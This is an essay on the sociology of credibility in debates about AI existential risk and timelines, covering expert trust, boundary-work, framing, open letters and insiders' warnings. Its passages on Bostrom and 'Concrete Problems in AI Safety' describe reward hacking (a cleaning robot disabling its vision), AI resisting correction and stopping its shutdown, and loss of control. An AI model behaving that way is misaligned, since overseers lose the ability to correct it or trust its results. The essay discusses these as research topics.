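# How claims about AI risk and timelines come to be treated as credible or fringe

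## What boundary-work is and why audiences need signs of credibility

Public debate about advanced artificial intelligence focuses largely on two kinds of claim. The first is that AI could do catastrophic harm. In the most extreme case, the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects is called existential risk. The second is a forecast, or timeline, of when AI will reach a given level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human performance in nearly all fields. Some scientists, officials and journalists treat these claims as sober warnings, while others dismiss them as fringe speculation. What counts as fringe has changed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, describe worries that once belonged to science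 fiction and now shape debate in the technology industry, politics and the media, although people still disagree sharply about whether AI could escape human control.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same order. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories kept it to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The statement gave no argument, probability or date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. Undark noted that the signatories also included a sitting member of Congress, a former state supreme court justice and hundreds of people who identified themselves as "AI Scientists", and that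 many signatories build the technology they were warning about. Readers deciding whether to believe the warning had little to go on except who had signed it and what the signatories stood to gain or lose.

### Trusting what one cannot check

Readers of science, and scientists themselves, nearly always have to rely on other people's word. In *Here and Everywhere*, a survey of his field, the historian of science Steven Shapin (1995) writes that scientific knowledge "is held massively on trust". The director of a large physics experiment does not have direct knowledge of every part of it, and a seventeenth-century English naturalist typically had to depend on other people's reports of icebergs. Checking a claim oneself still requires trusting others. A History News Network piece on Shapin's work gives the example of a man who might test his ethanol, and notes that he would then have to trust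 more people, including whoever made the instruments.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two people over the other when both claim expertise in a field but contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of his own in that field, or none he would rely on, so he cannot judge the two by comparing their views with his. Goldman defines an expert as someone who, whatever their reputation, has a large stock of true beliefs in the field and the skill to use them to answer new questions. The novice can see a person's reputation but has to infer whether they have this knowledge and skill, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he might use.

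A novice can listen to the experts' arguments, but most of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. He may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is some indication of who knows more. This can mislead him, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is.

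He can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Here Goldman uses a little probability theory. Let H be the disputed claim. When expert X endorses H, the novice should shift his belief according to a ratio: the probability that X would endorse H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would endorse it if it were false. Suppose the figures are 80% and 20%. The ratio is 4, and a novice who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. If a second expert, Y, is just as reliable and reaches her view independently, she contributes another factor of 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and confidence rises to about 94%. What matters for Y, though, is how likely she is to agree *given that X already believes H*:

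P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y simply follows X, she is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right, so the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence, nor would that of a thousand such followers. Y's agreement can count even if she is not fully independent, as long as she is at least somewhat more likely to agree with X when X is right. How much evidence a list of signatures provides therefore depends on how the signatories formed their opinions, which readers can't learn from the list itself.

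Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the certifiers consider basic. Credentials therefore cannot reveal a mistake that the whole field shares.

The fourth kind of evidence, interests and biases, is often the easiest for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But both experts may have something at stake, or an entire research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funds. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, suspects that often all the experts have possible biases, or the novice does not know which of them do.

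Goldman thinks the last kind, track records, may be the best. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answers when they are given can sometimes check them later, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and open to everybody at another. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether the sun would be eclipsed over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there will know on the day. A person who repeatedly gets such things right in advance must have some way of knowing that other people lack, and a novice can establish this without becoming an expert.

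Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and later writers have been more critical of the project. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, accepts that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, and also raises doubts about whether judging the speakers' reliability will dependably lead them to a better justified view. People still have to decide whom to believe, and they use these five signs, or rough substitutes, whether or not the signs deserve that trust.

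### Credibility and warrant

Goldman asks what a novice is entitled to believe, which is different from what novices do believe. The credibility of a claim is how far people believe it; its warrant is how far the evidence and argument entitle them to. Shapin (1995), in *Cordelia's Love*, treats credibility as a research subject in its own right. The title refers to *King Lear*. As the New York Review of Books explains, Lear demands that his daughters declare their love, two of them answer with rhetoric, and Cordelia simply speaks the truth and finds that this is not enough. Lear believed her sisters' unwarranted claims and not her warranted one.

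Sociologists who study credibility apply the same analysis whether they think a claim is true or false. This rule comes from David Bloor, a founder of the Edinburgh school in the sociology of science, who wrote in 1976 that a sociology of knowledge should be causal, impartial between truth and falsity, symmetrical in its explanations, and applicable to itself. *SOCI 325*, a university course on the subject, quotes all four principles. Symmetry means that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Without it, a historian says that the winners of a dispute won because they were right and the losers lost because of their politics or vanity, and never finds out how the winners persuaded anyone.

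Bloor recommends "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, which presupposes that some are true and some are false. Many readers have taken him to mean that all beliefs are equally good, but he rejected that reading when Briatte (2007) put it to him in *Interview with David Bloor*. He also denied that scientists, on his account, ignore evidence. Evidence can be one of the causes of a belief, but it is not the only one.

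Both sides of the AI argument are tempted to confuse a claim's credibility with its warrant. Showing that a warning spread because famous people signed it, or that a critic of the warning has a professional reputation to protect, does not establish whether the warning or the criticism is warranted. Researchers have studied both credibility and warrant. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos examines which social groups shaped the idea of AI as an existential threat. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues address warrant by assessing popular objections to that idea as philosophical arguments.

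### Boundary-work

Few things raise a claim's credibility as much as being counted as science. Philosophers long tried to say what makes a claim scientific, a question they call the problem of demarcation. Auguste Comte pointed to reasoning and observation. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to social norms such as disinterestedness and organised scepticism. None of these criteria held up well, because other activities shared the supposed marks of science and working scientists often lacked them. By 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan was calling demarcation a pseudo-problem.

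The sociologist Thomas Gieryn set aside the philosophical question of what separates science from non-science because people draw the line every day without settling it. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how people do this. He called the practice boundary-work and defined it as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" in order to construct a social boundary that excludes some other activity. The word "selected" is important because it means that scientists choose which characteristics to emphasize.

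His first case is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more money and teaching posts for science. His rivals were the Church and the engineers and craftsmen. The Church had such authority over education and explanations of nature that the government called national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall encouraged an experiment, never run, in which the nation would pray for one hospital and somebody would compare its death rates before and after. The engineers and craftsmen had built the steam engine and the telegraph with little apparent help from scientists. Tyndall described science as practical and empirical when arguing against the Church, a matter of checking theories against facts, but as theoretical and pure when arguing against the engineers. He said that brewers had learned the conditions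 of success but not the reasons for it, and that asking what use science was would be like asking the practical value of the *Iliad*.

Tyndall's descriptions of science as practical and as pure are in tension, but Gieryn does not accuse him of lying. Science is both, so a speaker can honestly describe it in different ways, and the speaker's interests guide the choice. This part of the theory carries over best to other disputes because it allows a description to be sincere, accurate as far as it goes, and convenient for the speaker.

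Tyndall was using boundary-work to extend the authority of science into areas that others controlled. Scientists also use it to expel rivals who call themselves scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the theory that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that bumps on the skull reveal the organs' sizes. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that he had religious ambitions, that he let popular opinion decide technical questions, and that his theory was too vague to refute. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements against one of Combe's claims about the cerebellum, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He also compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and he never got a phrenological section in the British Association for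 the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but still excluded Combe.

The third use is to protect autonomy. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration wanted tighter control of scientific publications that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that universities produce basic knowledge, that very little militarily useful technology had leaked through them, and that espionage and trade were to blame for the leaks. In the same report, the panel reminded legislators that American technological leadership rests on basic research. The panel separated science from technology when it discussed controls, even though it linked the two when it discussed funding.

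Gieryn expected the same style to appear within science, between disciplines and schools of thought. This matters for AI, where people with scientific credentials on both sides dispute which of them is doing science.

### Framing

Speakers can also affect how an audience receives a claim by choosing how to describe the matter, without arguing about anybody's standing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in order to promote a particular view of it. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. One sentence can do several of these things, and a frame need not do all four. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war identified certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression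 and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

Entman illustrates how much selection can matter with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and offered two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. Other people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the certain option and 78% chose the gamble. Both programmes would save 200 people on average, however they were described.

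Entman adds that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one risks seeming unreliable or not being understood. Campaigners on AI choose their terms with such effects in mind. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and propose reframing the subject in more concrete terms. Their advice concerns credibility and attention, and has no bearing on how probable extinction is.

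### Risk claims and timeline claims

A risk claim is about what would happen if a certain kind of AI existed, or how likely that outcome is, while a timeline claim is about when that AI will exist. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* quotes a risk claim with no date from a recent book: "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." A person could accept this claim while expecting nobody to build such AI for two centuries, or could expect AGI within three years and think it will be harmless. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* disputes the risk but does not dispute the timeline, arguing that physical limits and constraints would impede a superintelligent system before it could "go rogue".

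If someone gives a 50% chance that AGI will exist by 2040 and a 10% chance that AGI built by then would cause a catastrophe, their estimates imply a 5% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by 2040 (50% × 10%). Two people can agree on the 5% while disagreeing about both of the estimates that produce it.

They also differ in how an audience can check them. If a timeline has a date and a clear definition, anybody can check it when the date comes, as with Goldman's eclipse, though definitions of AGI vary. A claim that AI will cause extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would survive to confirm it. Partial evidence can accumulate from experiments or smaller accidents, but judging it takes expertise. So audiences are apt to judge people who warn of the risk by their dates, which they can check. A missed date is fair evidence about a forecaster's judgement, but weak evidence about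 whether the system would be dangerous when it did arrive.

### One statement in three settings

The claim that AI more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone looks like a measurement if a listener first meets it as a survey result, such as "half of the researchers who replied put the chance at 5% or more". The natural response is to place it among other hazards that have been given probabilities. The result comes from a real survey by AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers, and an editor could have reported just as accurately that half of the respondents put the chance below 5%. A listener who accepts the result is relying on the agreement of experts, and should ask how independently they reached their views and who declined to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the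 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions presupposed the existential-risk perspective.

The same statement could appear in a resignation letter without the number: "I am leaving the company because I believe that what we are building could kill everyone." The listener will probably conclude that the writer has inside knowledge and is sincere, having given up a salary to say it. The cause of the problem now seems to be the employer's conduct, and the obvious remedy is for somebody to supervise the employer. These conclusions rest on evidence about the writer's interests, which supports the writer's sincerity much better than the writer's accuracy. The letter strengthens the case for the claim if it describes something that outsiders could not have seen, but if it only reports a belief, it adds one more opinion, perhaps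 one that the writer's colleagues already share.

In the third setting, the statement is the plot of a film in which a machine turns on its makers. The cause is a villain, the remedy is a hero, and viewers don't think they should write to a legislator. Journalists can bring this frame into news with a single comparison. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a 2023 headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" rising up "Like the Terminator". A listener who knows the claim mainly in this form may dismiss it as made up, or may picture red-eyed robots and fear the wrong thing. The claim's resemblance to a film plot is not evidence for or against it, because screenwriters choose plots that will hold an audience, and they have also made films about pandemics and asteroid strikes.

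## How the danger of advanced AI became a respectable subject for scientists

AI researchers had their own reasons for avoiding anything that sounded like a film plot. Big promises had already cost their field funding twice, in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, when investors and governments cut back after the thinking machines that researchers had predicted fell short. People in the field call these periods AI winters. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on historical documents and interviews with 25 specialists in Britain, shows that some important later work was not presented as AI. When Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and their colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009, they used none of the vocabulary of AI, though this collection of labelled photographs later helped set off the current boom.

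The specialists told Galanos that hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear more than the research could deliver, though many admitted to exaggerating a little in grant applications. Anyone who warned of dangerous human-level machines was also predicting human-level machines, and risked the same embarrassment as the people who had promised them. The evidence that this risk kept researchers quiet is indirect, consisting of words they avoided and what some told an interviewer years later.

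### The 2009 panel and overpopulation on Mars

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, convened leading researchers for a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the subject. The panel conferred by email for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), welcomed the symbolic link to the 1975 meeting but said the similarity ended there. They wrote that the biologists had faced fast and alarming developments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists found somewhat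 disappointing.

One of the panel's three subgroups considered the "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves, which might then do the same. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a coming "singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were not worried. The interim report gives no probabilities for them and little explanation beyond the remark about slow progress.

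The chairs attributed the worry to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. They could have named the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Gieryn described this kind of selection. Popular novels did spread the idea, and naming them as its source made it easier to leave outside the field. Yet the same subgroup wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems and "minimize unexpected outcomes", and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was. Verification was a subject for computer scientists, and a researcher could work on it without mentioning loss of control, which was seen as a subject for novelists.

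The best-known dismissal of the danger came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". The rest of the headline, "from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence", gives readers a reason to trust Ng before they reach his argument.

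Ng allowed that overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem hundreds of years from now. His comparison is therefore a claim about timelines, and it assumes that people can safely wait to work on the problem until it is close. It doesn't address whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and it becomes weaker if advanced AI is expected sooner. In an answer on the question site Quora, which HuffPost republished, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He was still using the comparison in March 2017, when Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that there was no clear path to sentient AI and that talk of evil machines was distracting people from lost jobs. By then other researchers had described how AI could be dangerous without being evil or sentient.

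### Famous outsiders

Well-known people, most of them from outside AI, had meanwhile taken up the subject. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote an article in the Independent tied to the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. They warned, according to a University of Nottingham blog, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". One co-author, Stuart Russell, had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

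That summer Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people, if its goals were even slightly wrong, might resist correction and pursue those goals at humanity's expense. The worry now had a book-length argument from an academic publisher, and journals reviewed it. The title of Brundage's review in *Futures*, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), suggests that many readers still needed persuading to do so. By December, the book and recent remarks by Hawking and Elon Musk had "the media buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Most people who heard the claim that year heard it from Hawking, a cosmologist, or Musk, who ran car and rocket companies.

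In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) uses the term "expanding experts" for people with undeniable expertise in their own fields but questionable knowledge of AI. The press treats their authority as extending to AI. For a chronology, Galanos collected public warnings from 2014 to 2018 by prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs, including Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and the physicist Max Tegmark, and compared them with policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos argues that a small number of celebrated people established the picture of AI as an existential threat in the newspapers, that officials adopted it from there, and that AI specialists were largely absent from both the press and policy discussions.

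Three of the documents appeared in October 2016, from a House of Commons committee, a policy department of the European Parliament and a committee of the US National Science and Technology Council. All three called for close attention to the ethical and legal implications of AI and robotics, including scenarios in which AI escapes control. The American document favoured cooperation between researchers and industry, the European one early regulation, and the British one coordination between regulators and industrial policy. Galanos saw the influence of the famous commentators in all three texts, and found that the drafters had consulted few AI specialists. Hawking's name appeared often in that year's proposals for regulating AI and robots.

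Guy Verhofstadt (2017), a former Belgian prime minister who was then a member of the European Parliament, openly cited Hawking in support of his argument for European rules on AI. Hawking had himself pointed to the work of politicians, and Verhofstadt cited his observation that some European legislators had already started on such rules.

Galanos recommended that governments bring AI experts into policymaking and that researchers investigate the networks connecting the commentators with the new institutes for studying the future. Bostrom directed one such institute at Oxford and had ties to three others, and Hawking and Musk both advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement among people who advise the same institutes and read the same book is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

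The chronology shows the order of events more clearly than their causes. Officials in three places may have been responding to real progress in AI, which is how another group of scholars explained the coincidence of October 2016. Policymakers could also hear warnings from famous people and set them aside. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI, which had more specialist advice, discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* complained that the Lords had ignored Hawking, Musk and Gates. The committee's conclusion fits Galanos's view that specialists would have changed the conversation.

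A more basic problem was that AI researchers had no settled expertise on the question. They knew how existing systems worked, but nobody had experience of machines more capable than people, and the researchers' forecasts differed widely. The World Economic Forum article cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human jobs this century but found it very hard to say when. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in which respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. The main thing Galanos's interviewees agreed on was that they had different views of what AI is.

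In 2014 neither Hawking nor the AAAI panel nor anyone else could show that they met Goldman's definition of an expert on superintelligence. Galanos makes a good case against treating Hawking and Musk as authorities on AI, but that does not make the people who build AI authorities on superintelligence. Their knowledge helps with part of the question, such as how learning systems go wrong, but much of the rest depends on philosophy, economics and guesswork.

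### Recasting the worry as accidents

The ways learning systems go wrong gave scientists enough material for a research programme. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded, released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It recommended only more research, on making AI do "what we want" and on gaining its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and it did not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". More than 70 scientists and safety researchers signed at the start, according to a notice from the Cambridge centre, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 8,000.

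The letter's signatories disagreed about much else. They included Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years from outside the universities. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the researchers most closely associated with deep learning, the method behind the boom, also signed. So did Horvitz, Selman and at least three other members of their AAAI panel, which the letter cites as an earlier product of the same concerns. That description fits the panel's request for research on verification, but is generous given its proposal to reassure the public. The panel had mostly treated the subject as material for fiction, but at the end of the year AAAI's own *AI Magazine* printed the text, which gave the subject a milder name, as a letter from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015).

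*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed experiments on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by a wrong objective, a careless learning process or another mistake in building the system. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and at least two had signed the open letter. They noted that public discussion had dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They thought accidents could be discussed without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

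"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its main example. If its designers reward the robot only for finishing a task, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect). If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision (reward hacking). It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away, so it has to behave well with little supervision (scalable oversight). It should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and it should notice when habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

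The robot that blinds itself has the same defect as Bostrom's superintelligence, because it achieves its written objective in a way that defeats what its designers intended. But the robot example is a smaller problem that researchers can work on. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could penalise the robot according to how far its surroundings are from their starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that this robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. A reader can find the flaw in each proposal and suggest a repair without having any opinion about human extinction.

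"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents some of the most alarming ideas in modest form. It considers penalising a system for gaining influence over its environment, and proposes starting from a measure called empowerment, roughly the amount of information that the system's possible actions carry about its future state. It notes that this measures precision more than impact, since a button that cuts off power to a million homes would count as only one bit. The possibility that a machine might stop people from shutting it down is a central theme of the public warnings, but the paper mentions it in a parenthesis, as an interesting problem in its own right.

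Four years later Critch and Krueger, who did want to discuss extinction, reported that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed it explicitly and at length. They offered four possible reasons. First, survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is hard for any single researcher to take on as an objective. Second, computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their work might do. Third, most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems, and researchers explained it through those problems because they were concrete. Fourth, the idea of extinction from AI had first become popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off. The third and fourth reasons describe the bargain of 2016, although Critch and Krueger offered them as plausible history and did not test them. They considered the third "a feature, not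 a bug", because it let people with different concerns work together.

A researcher could accept that a robot might break a vase without accepting that a later system might kill everyone, so the growing respectability of the first claim lent little support by itself to the second. A remedy for broken vases also might not work on a much more capable system, and Critch and Krueger warned that techniques which succeed on present systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. The office-robot example also involves only one robot and one set of designers, while a large part of Critch and Krueger's agenda concerns situations with several developers, owners or systems. In such situations, each may behave reasonably and the group may still end in disaster, as in a race to deploy first.

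Because the definition of an accident depends on what the designer intended, it also excludes cases where a system does exactly what its owner wants at somebody else's expense. Amodei and colleagues said that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but they left all of it out of their paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original problems with real deployments and looked for aspects of the failures that the 2016 scheme did not cover. The narrow definition had helped make safety respectable among machine-learning researchers, but it left safety and ethics as separate subjects, and that separation became a public quarrel in 2023.

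### From a pause to a sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time asking all laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). If they did not, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review might become important "at some point" and argued that this point had already come.

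Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the release, and the number eventually passed 30,000. They included Bengio and Russell, but the coverage focused on Musk. His foundation was a major donor to the institute, and he had co-founded OpenAI and left it on bad terms. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also reported that several signatures were false, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify names, but for some days anyone had been able to add one to a list meant to show expert agreement.

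The most damaging replies came from people whose research the letter cited. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Google had dismissed Gebru partly because of her work on it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) described the objections of four cited experts, and Bender and her co-authors published a formal response on March 31. Mitchell told Reuters that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and that the letter relied on questionable assumptions and promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Bender said that the letter, though presented as a warning about the dangers of AI, added to the hype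 about it.

Citing a paper does not imply that its authors agree, but in an open letter it can easily look that way, and these authors did not want their authority used to support the letter. They objected that its threshold was vague, which was a real defect because the letter's demand depended on it. Their complaint about priorities would stand even if the warning were true, because it concerned whose injuries should come first. Their remark about who benefited was an argument about motive and did not address whether the danger was real. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement, over whether people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. It also finds that the two supposed camps support many of the same policies.

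On May 1, 2023, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after a decade there. Hinton explained that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had acted responsibly. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. The objection to Hawking did not apply to Hinton, who had co-written the 1986 paper that established backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and LeCun. Galanos regards Hinton's new role as instrumental in a wider shift, in which neural networks became synonymous with AI and their best-known inventor became a commentator on existential risk. But the award could not settle whether the danger was real, because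 Bengio sided with Hinton and LeCun came to the opposite conclusion.

Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement, which had more than 350 initial signatories according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had not signed the call for a pause. In Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that "existential risk" would have been a Rorschach test because people take it to mean many things. The drafters chose "risk of extinction" to make clear that they did not mean a damaged economy, though many of them also worried about other risks.

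The 2015 open letter had gathered signatures by leaving the danger vague. The May 2023 statement bluntly named the danger as extinction but set no threshold or deadline and gave companies no instructions. An executive could therefore agree that extinction should be a global priority and continue training models. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, again from the Future of Life Institute, was only about 30 words long but again included a demand. It called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had signed the May 2023 statement, did not.

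| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Several paragraphs, with citations | One sentence, 22 words | One sentence, about 30 words |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
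| Signatories | Over 1,100 at release, later over 30,000; Musk, Wozniak, Bengio | Over 350 at release; Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis | Over 134,000; Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Bannon |

The reception changed between March and May. Critics could attack the pause letter for its threshold, citations, false signatures and best-known backer, but in the single-sentence statement they had mostly the claim itself to attack. LeCun called the doom-laden talk "preposterously ridiculous", and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven that there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950. The statement included no argument that could answer her objection. Heaven nevertheless concluded that views once considered extreme had become "mainstream talking points". The statement was also easy to repeat. In January 2026, a British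 peer read it to a House of Lords committee and mentioned winners of Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

The statement's brevity probably helped, since each extra clause gives a potential signatory a reason to refuse. The Turing Award winners who signed probably helped too, though Bengio's signature had not protected the pause letter from criticism. Nobody can separate these effects with only two cases, especially since Hinton resigned and the public spent two more months using chatbots between them. The statement also demanded nothing, which may have mattered as much as its brevity or its prominent signatories, because it allowed people building the technology to sign.

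AAAI returned to long-term futures in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's outgoing president and another signatory of the 2015 letter, led the work. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the report, which covers 17 topics, and a later video discussion in which contributors took up AGI first. The association also surveyed 475 researchers, and Brookings reports that 76% of them thought scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The 2009 panel had similarly doubted an intelligence explosion, but the association now published researchers' doubts as findings in a report with a chapter on AGI.

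## Insiders' warnings and the argument about motive

Hinton left Google before he warned the public, but most of the people who know the newest AI systems well still work for the companies that build them. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic can use unreleased models and hear what executives say in private. The company also pays such researchers partly in stock, which is worth more if investors think the technology is immensely powerful. Some listeners therefore treat an employee's warning as a report from someone who has seen the danger, while others treat it as marketing. Outside critics have no stock to protect, but they have not seen the unreleased models.

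In *The AI safety vibe shift*, the technology columnist Newton (2026) writes that AI companies make "flawed messengers" because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame, or seeking rules that suit them. He thinks this helps explain why the mainstream dismissed existential risk as a fantasy. Newton has an interest of his own because his fiancé works at Anthropic, as he discloses at the start of the column.

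### How insiders try to disarm suspicion

People tend to trust a statement more when it harms the speaker's interests. American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make them only if he believed them. This principle is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about which statements are damaging. A car company loses sales when one of its engineers says that the brakes fail, but when an engineer at an AI company says that its product may one day overpower humanity, some investors will conclude that the product is very powerful. An admission that the company does not know how to control the product is harder to mistake for advertising.

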